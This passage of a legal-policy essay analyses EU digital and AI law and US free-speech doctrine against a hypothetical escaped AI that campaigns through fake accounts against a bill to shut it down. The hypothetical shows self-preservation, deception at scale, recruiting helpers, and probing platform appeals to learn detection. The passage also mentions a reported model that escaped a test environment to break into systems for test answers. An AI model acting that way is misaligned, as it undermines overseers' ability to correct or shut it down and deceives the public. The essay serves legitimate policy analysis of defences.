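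A company may hesitate to restrain a system its customers like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Nobody showed that GPT-4o had encouraged the protests. A system that did encourage protest, in private conversations with millions of subscribers, would put pressure on the company responsible for switching it off. *Moody* would protect the company's right to refuse the protesters' demands, but the company would have to be willing to lose those customers.

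## The European Union's systemic-risk duties and manipulation ban

American law lets a platform ignore a network of fake accounts. The European Union (EU) requires the largest platforms to assess in advance how people or machines could abuse their services, and to take reasonable steps against the harm. This requirement is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. A separate law, the AI Act of 2024, bans some manipulative uses of AI.

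### How the Digital Services Act works

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates each one as a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE), usually starting from the company's own user count. Amazon reported in February 2023 that its store was above the threshold, and the Commission sent it preliminary findings five days later, according to *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025). Amazon asked the EU's General Court to cancel the resulting designation and lost.

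The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. Article 34 requires the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, which are society-wide harms that arise from the design of its service or from the way people use it. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it adds any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The text that the Council of the European Union adopted lists four groups of risk:

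- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, media pluralism, privacy and the rights of the child
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

The company must also consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service" influences these risks, which describes the campaign against the shutdown bill almost exactly. Automation isn't itself a listed risk, however, so a platform must assess whether the fake accounts threaten something on the list. If thousands of invented voters wrote to legislators about a bill, the harm to civic discourse would be easy to show.

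Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. The company chooses the measures, which might include redesigning a feature, changing its rules, moderating faster, adjusting its recommendations or prominently marking realistic deepfakes. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators who work with the Commission, notes in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) that companies must pay particular attention to how such measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

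Under Article 37, an independent firm audits the company every year at the company's expense. The auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, may not serve for more than ten years in a row, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.

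Article 40 lets outsiders check the company's account of itself. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of its algorithms. University researchers can apply for internal data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. A wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can collect data that is already public on the service. Such a team might notice 3,000 suspicious accounts that a platform had missed or ignored. The system for internal data has started slowly. Germany's regulator received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

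Companies must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but they may leave out details that would weaken the security of their service or undermine public security. Those details could include how they catch bots.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it can't easily shut a service out of Europe. Peers (2026), a law professor, describes the threshold for a ban as very high, because a ban essentially requires that a company refuse to remove illegal content, and the process involves a court. The EU would have no counterpart to Congress's law against TikTok.

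The Commission has a faster procedure for emergencies. If the Board recommends it, and extraordinary circumstances create a serious threat to public security or public health in a significant part of the EU, the Commission may require large services to assess and limit their own contribution to the threat. Its decision may last up to three months, with one extension of up to three more, and the company still chooses the measures. An AI system that was copying itself onto servers and recruiting helpers in several countries might justify such a decision, but one that only argued against a bill would not.

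### Lawful posts

The DSA relies on other EU and national laws, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, to define illegal content. A post against a shutdown bill is therefore as legal on a designated platform as it would be in a newspaper, even if AI wrote it. The Commission examines whether a company's whole system for handling risks is adequate, and Articles 34 and 35 do not let it order the removal of a particular lawful post.

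The list of risks includes harm to free expression, so a platform can also fail by removing too much. Deleting every post that mentioned the bill would end the AI's campaign, but it would also silence the bill's human opponents, and the platform would have to count that as a harm. Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to consider users' freedom of expression when they enforce their own rules, a duty they do not have under American law. European users are entitled to a reason for most removals, and they can appeal to the platform and then to an outside dispute body.

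These rights belong to natural and legal persons, so an AI acting on no one's behalf doesn't have them. But platforms can't always tell which accounts have a person behind them, so the AI could appeal all 3,000 suspensions in the names of its invented users and learn from the replies, which must disclose whether software detected the content. The DSA exempts platforms from giving reasons to senders of deceptive, high-volume *commercial* content, but political spam isn't commercial. Platforms may, after a warning, stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file baseless ones, but an AI could spread its complaints across thousands of accounts. Deleting the word "commercial" from the exemption would close most of this gap.

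A more serious criticism is that the risk duties may suppress lawful speech indirectly. Nobody has precisely defined "negative effects on civic discourse", and the measures in Article 35 include changing a platform's rules and how it enforces them, which in practice often means removing lawful posts. A cautious company that could be fined 6% of turnover may find it safest to remove more. The duty to protect expression should discourage this, but outsiders notice harmful posts that stay up far more easily than harmless posts that are removed.

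### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE. It was the first generative AI service in the strictest tier (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026 (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). That is more than three times the threshold and more than the 119 million declared for Microsoft's Bing, but well below Google Search's 364 million.

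The DSA defines a search engine as a service on which people can search, in principle, all websites and get results "in any format". The Commission found that ChatGPT, a "hybrid service", meets this definition because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi had argued for this reading in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), because the definition doesn't require a list of links. The AI Act also supports this reading. Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026) quotes a passage in the Act's preamble that describes chatbots as serving as search engines when they search websites and combine what they find into one answer.

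OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Article 34 will require it to assess how ChatGPT affects elections and civic discourse, even though OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its own safety framework in 2025. It will also have to submit to audits and give researchers access to data. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects compliance to be harder for an AI company than for a traditional platform, because models and features change often and each major change may need a new assessment.

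It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The figure of 159 million counts only people who use search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for at least 46% of prompts. The model may answer the rest from what it learned in training, which on a narrow reading of the definition is not searching websites. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that a model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge much as an index does and serves the same need. That argument stretches the definition a long way, since its drafters plainly had websites in mind.

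Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, offer a better route. Article 34 covers a designated service "and its related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. That seems right, because the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches first. Whether the chat function is covered matters for persuasion, since a chatbot can change someone's mind without searching. They also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, so it may be willing to leave part of a product uncovered.

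Many AI services remain outside the strictest tier. At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT, Google Search and Bing were the only designated search engines. AI features built into a designated service can come under that service's duties. Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, "as Grok is". The tier excludes stand-alone assistants with fewer than 45 million EU users, open-weight models that people run at home, and most private messaging. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 only because of its public Channels feature. A misaligned AI that used small services and private chats would therefore mostly avoid the companies with these duties.

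### What the Commission has enforced

On December 5, 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, fining X €120 million for three breaches. The breach most relevant to persuasion was X's blue checkmark, which misled people about which accounts were certified (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X sold the mark without meaningfully checking who bought it, so a bot could look like a verified person for a monthly fee. The other breaches were a poor public database of advertisements and obstacles for researchers seeking public data, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

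In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix the database and research access. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Board had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X got six months to carry out the plan. It is also challenging the fine in the General Court. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accused officials of bias, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026).

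The Commission later fined two online shops. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the systemic risks of illegal products, and AliExpress €550 million in July for failing to curb the sale of illegal and counterfeit goods. The Temu decision shows that the Commission will punish a bad risk assessment in itself, but the case concerned products that are clearly illegal, such as dangerous toys. None of the three fines required the Commission to decide whether lawful speech had harmed civic discourse.

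The European Commission has come closest to applying these duties to automated political campaigns in its investigation of TikTok, which it opened in December 2024 to determine whether the platform had properly managed the risk of coordinated fake activity and automated use. Romania's constitutional court had just annulled a presidential election after declassified intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. If the case produces a decision, it will clarify what platforms must do about automated political campaigns much more than the fine on X did.

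X's chatbot, Grok, may provide an earlier test. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok let users undress people in photographs, and they made at least 23,000 sexualized images of children. The Commission opened an investigation on January 26, 2026 and had not reached a decision by early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they can't act firmly on this one. If X may decide that its chatbot is out of scope, other companies can decide the same about persuasive chatbots.

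These cases are slow. The Commission fined Temu about two years after designating it, and it has no deadline for finishing an investigation. A legislature would have voted on the shutdown bill long before such a case ended.

### The American objection

The Trump administration regards the DSA as censorship of American companies and their users. The United States has imposed visa bans on Europeans involved in technology regulation, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's case in the General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate, who accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign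 right" to make laws to protect its citizens, and that the Commission has plenty of evidence and will let the court decide.

The fine on X is weak evidence of censorship. X could have avoided it by labeling its paid checkmarks honestly and opening its data, without deleting a post. Critics have better evidence in a letter Breton published in August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. He reminded Musk of X's duty to deal with harmful content, mentioned the open investigation, and promised to use the Commission's full set of tools. The Commission said it had not approved the letter. Under the factors the Supreme Court endorsed in *Vullo*, such a letter from an American regulator would probably look like a threat.

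In a July 2025 report, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee objected to a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The exercise was hypothetical and not binding, but companies respond to informal signals from a regulator that can fine them. They may also apply one set of rules worldwide because it is cheaper, in which case European expectations would affect what Americans can post.

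Europeans can fairly reply that the DSA puts these decisions in writing and lets companies challenge them in court, whereas much American pressure on platforms has been informal. The DSA's weakness is that its enforcer, the Commission, is a political body that also negotiates trade deals. Schaal and colleagues suggest independent oversight so that the Commission's choice of whom to investigate doesn't depend on its own politics or on foreign threats. That reform would also answer part of the American complaint.

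### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act goes further than any American law that has survived review, because Article 5(1)(a) forbids a kind of influence. It has applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to establish each of these elements:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
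2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort the behavior of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

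The ban applies regardless of the topic or the side the system takes, and it covers a technique's effect as well as its aim. A company can't defend itself by showing that it meant no harm if the harm resulted from the manipulation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic injuries, and ordinary lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. A scammer who clones a relative's voice to get someone's savings meets all five elements.

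Political argument will rarely meet every element of the manipulation ban. A chatbot that gives a voter a long list of accurate reasons to oppose the shutdown bill hasn't impaired the voter's ability to decide, even if it has changed the voter's mind. If it pretends to be a nurse or invents statistics, the technique is deceptive and a regulator might establish the first four elements. The fifth, harm, would still be hard to prove, since phoning a legislator injures nobody and the damage from a defeated bill is remote. The case of the technician who copies the AI's files comes much closer to meeting the fifth element, because the technician may lose a job or face prosecution and the copied system could hurt others.

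It would also be difficult to find a defendant. The Act regulates providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems under their own authority. The shutdown case has no deployer because nobody is using the AI. Its developer may have placed an earlier version on the market, but according to the Act's preamble, it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behavior when the cause lies outside the provider's control and the provider could not reasonably have foreseen it. The guidelines recognize that systems can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, and they are more lenient with a provider that took proper precautions. A developer that had seen its model manipulate testers and released it anyway would face serious legal risk.

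### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The AI Act separately requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks before anything goes wrong. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, tells companies how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must show compliance in another way.

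The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: offensive hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Unlike the DSA, the code therefore covers a model that concentrates on one legislator. Conversations over many turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect are particular concerns. The shutdown campaign would also count as a loss of control, which covers models that seek power or resist being shut down.

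Signatories must write a safety framework, test their models, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must also report serious incidents. If a model copies its own weights out of the company, the developer must make a first report within five days of learning of it. If the developer notices the copying, that rule could do more against the shutdown campaign than the ban on manipulation, because officials would learn that the system was loose before many people had heard its arguments.

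These duties restrict testing and release rather than anything a user posts. Regulators can accept a company's decision to release a persuasive model, and the code sets no maximum number of points by which a chatbot may move opinions. So far the European rules that apply to persuasive AI are these:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DSA risk assessment, audit and data access | Designated platforms and search engines | In force; for ChatGPT from January 2027 |
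| AI Act ban on manipulation | Providers and deployers of AI systems | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for the most capable models | Their developers | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| AI Act duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | In force since August 2026 |
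| AI Act duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest | Deployers, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | In force since August 2026 |

The exception in the last row resembles Crawford's test because it lets a human who takes responsibility for a text publish it without a label. Burges Salmon warns that the DSA's duties do not fully match the AI Act's, so OpenAI may have to assess the same risk twice under different definitions. Vergnolle, writing as a new AI Act ban on "nudification" tools took effect, wonders whether Europe should enforce the rules it has before adding more, and the DSA's record so far supports doing so.

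### RT France and a ban on a broadcaster

European governments can ban a whole outlet. On March 1, 2022, less than a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned the broadcasting of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in the EU. The ban was a sanction and did not rely on the DSA. It also prohibited cable and satellite operators, internet providers and video platforms from carrying the outlets' content.

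RT France, a channel based near Paris and funded by the Russian state, challenged the ban in court. In *RT France v. Council*, the General Court upheld it in July 2022, applying the proportionality test of the EU Charter. The judges accepted that Russia was using outlets it controlled for a propaganda campaign that threatened the EU's public order and security. They found that RT France's broadcasts from around that time had given great prominence to commentators who justified the invasion. They concluded that a warning banner would not have worked as well, and that the ban left the essence of free expression intact because it was temporary and reversible, and RT France could still do research and interviews.

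An American court would almost certainly have struck down a ban like the EU's on RT, and *Lamont* would protect an American's right to read what RT publishes. The European ruling gives governments only limited room for such bans, because it concerned a war, an outlet under the permanent control of the state waging it, and evidence from actual broadcasts. The judges also relied on the ban being temporary, which looks like a weaker argument now that the Council has repeatedly renewed it and added other outlets.

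Parts of the reasoning would also apply to an AI that campaigned for its own survival. The RT ban targeted a source regardless of what it broadcast, and was enforced through a limited number of carriers. The Council could similarly bar companies in the EU from hosting a named AI system or carrying its accounts. But it would need to show a comparably serious threat, and an unpopular opinion about a bill would not qualify. Evidence that the system had escaped, deceived people at scale and recruited helpers to keep it running would make a much stronger case. A ban on an AI would also be harder to apply than the ban on RT, which broadcast under its own name.

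### Whether Congress could copy the risk duty

California tried something similar to Article 34 on a smaller scale with AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social-media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. They had to disclose whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, what they did about each, and how many posts they had flagged. X Corp. sued. A trial judge upheld the law under the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures by businesses.

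The federal appeals court for the western states reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. It applied strict scrutiny because it held that the reports did not propose any sale and forced a company to express views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The law failed because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways, such as by having companies disclose whether they moderated certain categories without having to define them. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements. Weeks before the ruling, the same court had found another California law probably unconstitutional. Much like Articles 34 and 35, that law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk.

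If these rulings are right, Congress can't copy the DSA. Requiring a company to assess "negative effects on civic discourse" would force it to give an opinion about which speech is harmful. A duty to mitigate would be harder to defend, because the government would then fine platforms whose mix of posts it found too risky, and *Moody* forbids it to rebalance debate in that way. Including harm to freedom of expression among the risks wouldn't help, since American courts would object to the government weighing one harm against the other at all. The rulings come from one appeals court, and others may be more willing to uphold disclosure requirements, but few would be more lenient on mitigation.

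A narrower law would have a better chance in court. Congress could require platforms to report how many automated accounts they find, how quickly they remove them and how they check that an account has a person behind it, with an independent firm auditing the figures. These are facts about a company's own service, and they don't reveal an opinion about any post. Congress could also protect researchers who collect public data. It might require AI developers to publish how much their models changed people's opinions in a standard test. That number is factual, though a company could argue that the choice of test implies the model is dangerous. Deciding whether a model enables "harmful" manipulation, as the European code requires, calls for the kind of judgment the *X Corp.* court refused to compel.

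### The shutdown campaign in Europe

Suppose the shutdown bill is before the European Parliament and the AI runs its 3,000 accounts on a designated platform. The platform should already have considered automated abuse in its yearly assessment and have some way to detect it. It can delete the accounts under its own rules, and it risks a fine if it leaves them up because it agrees with their arguments. In the meantime, a regulator may ask for the platform's data and an explanation, and may lawfully threaten penalties if it doesn't comply.

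The AI may also buy advertisements. The platform's public database must show who paid for them. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, also requires a label naming the sponsor, on advertisements about legislation as well as elections. The AI could get past a careless platform by inventing a sponsor. Google and Meta have stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU, which blocks two of the largest channels more effectively than a label would.

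European law has limited reach over the AI's private chats. They fall outside the Digital Services Act's risk duties unless they take place on a designated service, and if the model runs on rented servers, no provider will warn people that they are talking to a machine. The bans on manipulation and on unlabeled political text would in principle apply to anyone who operated the system, but a regulator might be able to find only the people who help it. Someone who runs a copy of the AI as part of their work is a deployer under the AI Act and could be fined. Someone who runs one for purely personal reasons is exempt from the Act's deployer duties, so before acting against a campaign volunteer, a regulator would have to show that the exemption doesn't apply.

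## Whether defenses against cyberattacks and weapons escape the same limits

Free-speech law has shaped almost every defense against persuasion, in Europe as well as the United States. That makes persuasion harder to defend against than hacking or weapons only if the same law leaves the other defenses alone. The argument has four premises:

1. A strong defense needs chokepoints.
2. The chokepoints for persuasion carry speech.
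3. The law keeps governments from closing them.
4. The chokepoints for cyberattacks and weapons carry conduct or materials, which governments may control.

Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks. A physical weapon is not speech, but hacking tools consist of code, and weapons depend on knowledge that people can write down. American officials have tried to stop people from publishing a bomb design, an encryption program and files for 3D-printing a gun, and the publishers invoked the First Amendment each time.

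### Secrets, code and gun files

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin political magazine, prepared an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said it all came from unclassified sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to disclose data on nuclear weapons if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to print the technical parts. He wrote that he knew of no earlier order like it against an American publication.

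Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk". An official who wanted to restrain a dangerous AI's arguments would want to use the same reasoning, because an AI takeover might be as hard to reverse as a nuclear war.

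But Warren also found no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland remained free to argue that official secrecy was futile. A judge can cut a weapon's design from an article without removing its argument, but if the AI in the shutdown case writes an article against the bill, the argument is all a judge could cut.

The order didn't keep the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The government dropped the case, the appeals court vacated the order and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court ever reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it is a weak precedent. He had also noted a stronger barrier. "One does not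 build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because a country needs heavy industry and a team of gifted scientists to make one.

In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption programs as weapons under its export rules, and it counted posting one on the internet as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers explain ideas to one another in source code, much as mathematicians do in equations, and that the rules let officials refuse a license almost at will. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. Another appeals court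 agreed in 2000 that source code can be protected speech.

The film studios had more success in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and a 1998 statute banned distributing such tools. The appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech, but held that Congress had targeted what the program did when run, not the information it conveyed to a reader. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that barred Corley even from linking to copies on other sites.

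*Corley* gives governments considerable room to act against hacking tools, which, like the program in that case, do harm by running, whether or not anybody understands them. It gives governments almost no room to act against persuasion, because an argument takes effect only when somebody understands it and agrees.

People are still mostly free to talk about hacking. In August 2008, three MIT students planned to present flaws in the Boston subway's fare cards at a hacker conference, and the transit agency used the federal hacking statute to get a ten-day order blocking the talk. A second judge refused the agency's request to extend it because he thought the statute probably covered sending harmful code to a computer but not describing a weakness to an audience.

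Courts have been less willing to protect gun files. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for a 3D-printed pistol in 2013. The State Department told it to take them down under the arms-export rules, but copies have circulated online ever since. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to block the department, for a reason close to Warren's: the company's loss would be temporary, but nobody could ever recall the files. The judges avoided deciding whether the files were speech. New Jersey later made it a crime to give such files to people who aren't licensed gun makers. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed the company's challenge to that law, ruling that the files worked as tools and did not express ideas.

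### Manuals for crime

Of the things that could help someone make a weapon, plain instructions are the most like persuasion, because they have no function apart from what they tell a reader. Publishers of instructions usually win when they are sued. In 1988 two foragers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. Tone (2026) explains in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an essay for FIRE, that the appeals court applied product-liability law only to the physical book, not to the ideas in it. The court also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

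The main exception is a case about a manual for contract killers, published by Paladin Press. James Perry followed it in 1993 when he murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired him. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding the murders, and the company conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended criminals to use the book.

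The trial judge thought the First Amendment still protected the publisher, because the book taught murder without inciting it. The appeals court reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). According to MTSU's *Hit Man Manual*, the judges read *Brandenburg* to protect abstract teaching about violence but not preparing people to commit it. IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal. Paladin's insurer settled, and the company stopped selling the book. Paladin's concession made the case unusually easy, but in 2001 an Oregon court let a similar suit proceed without such a concession, because the book's content and marketing made its purpose plain.

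Congress drew nearly the same line in a 1999 statute on bomb-making. Teaching someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that a particular student plans to use it that way. Publishing the same facts without that intent or knowledge does not break this law.

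All of these rules require a guilty mind. If an AI system taught a stranger to build a weapon against its developer's wishes, prosecutors would have as much trouble naming a defendant as they would in the shutdown case. So when the government targets only words, its defenses against weapons have no great legal advantage over its defenses against persuasion.

### The Florida State University suits

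A lawsuit over a mass shooting may show how far *Rice* extends to chatbots. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The next spring Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court. According to Martin (2026), in the Associated Press story *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT answered the accused man's questions about weapons, the campus and the attention such attacks receive. Florida's attorney general had already announced a criminal investigation. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August, according to Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

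Joshi's claims include negligence, battery, defective design and failure to warn. She argues in her complaint that ChatGPT should have recognized the threat and alerted someone who could call the police. OpenAI replies that the information was widely available and that ChatGPT did not encourage a crime. It also argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi responds that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

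This case differs greatly from *Rice* because Paladin admitted that it wrote for criminals, while OpenAI built a general assistant that also helped the gunman with his homework. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, the columnist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) points out that, according to the complaint itself, ChatGPT suggested a therapist and twice referred him to a suicide hotline. She doubts that anyone could have identified a murderer from scattered questions that students, hunters and researchers also ask. If companies had to report every such user, she argues, the police would be overwhelmed by useless tips, and some people would move to foreign services that ignore American investigators.

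Tone cites a case in which families of terrorism victims sued Twitter over attackers who had used its site. The Supreme Court rejected their aiding-and-abetting claim because it rested on what the company had failed to do. Joshi's complaint that ChatGPT didn't connect the dots sounds similar. Negligence is easier to prove than aiding and abetting, but courts have rarely found that a publisher owes readers or third parties a duty of care.

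A claim that a company ignored a specific warning would be stronger. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) argues that a company may be liable for defamation if someone tells it that its model is repeating a particular falsehood and it takes no reasonable steps to stop it. The equivalent here would be a company that noticed a particular user's plans and ignored them. Families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have accused OpenAI of roughly that, and Miller (2026) expects their suits to give American courts a chance to decide whether chatbot conversations are protected speech.

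A ruling on whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's answers would affect persuasion as much as weapons. If the answers are protected, a state will struggle to penalize dangerous ones outside the narrow exceptions, just as it struggles to penalize persuasive ones. If they aren't, a state can more easily regulate both, along with answers that an attorney general merely dislikes.

### Controls on conduct and goods

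A government could lose every one of these speech disputes and still have strong defenses against hacking and weapons. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into a computer, whatever the intruder believes or wants to say. The act also makes it a crime to send a virus into someone's network, even though the virus is code. Tone, who opposes most suits over what chatbots tell people, accepts that ordinary liability law can apply when an AI system acts. The essay's example is an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's, to find the test answers.

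Since 2022 the United States has required licenses to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and no court has treated the chips as speech. Export controls mostly exempt published information and software. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the weights of the most powerful AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, but it exempted any model whose weights the public could download. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

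Biology has the clearest examples. After someone mailed anthrax to newsrooms and senators in 2001, Congress required laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins to register, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. A scientist can publish a paper about such a pathogen without registering, but must register to keep a sample. Congress could also require every company that makes DNA to screen its customers and their orders, and a First Amendment objection would have little chance of succeeding. Congress has moved slowly for other reasons. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 a new president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. The disguised orders in the MIT study exposed a technical weakness in screening, and no court prevented a fix.

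### Limits on what a model may say

Some AI safety rules would act earlier, on the model's answers. Salib thinks any effective set of safety laws must include such rules, because nobody can read a model's internal workings well enough to certify that it is safe, and users keep finding ways around its training. Regulators would therefore need a margin of safety. They would penalize a model that helped make tear gas, since that suggests a determined user could get its help with something far deadlier.

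If AI output is protected speech, a rule against dangerous answers would face strict scrutiny. The rule is content-based, because an official has to read an answer to tell whether it explains how to make a toxin. Salib expects that a law confined to the deadliest instructions might survive, but that one with a wide safety margin probably would not. The *Brandenburg* test would be no easier to meet, since a regulator who wants to act during testing can't show that lawless action is imminent.

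Even so, he ranks rules on dangerous outputs as the easiest to defend and rules on deceptive ones as harder. A legislature can describe help with a chemical weapon without mentioning politics, which it can't do for an argument against a shutdown bill. Rules on weapons therefore have an advantage even when they restrict words, though it shrinks as the safety margin grows.

Legislators have made a similar choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of one of these kinds:

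- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's definition, which lists theft by false pretenses but not persuasion. California also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The AI in the shutdown case has evaded its developer's control, so its escape could count if enough people died or enough property was lost, but the defeat of a bill would not count by itself.

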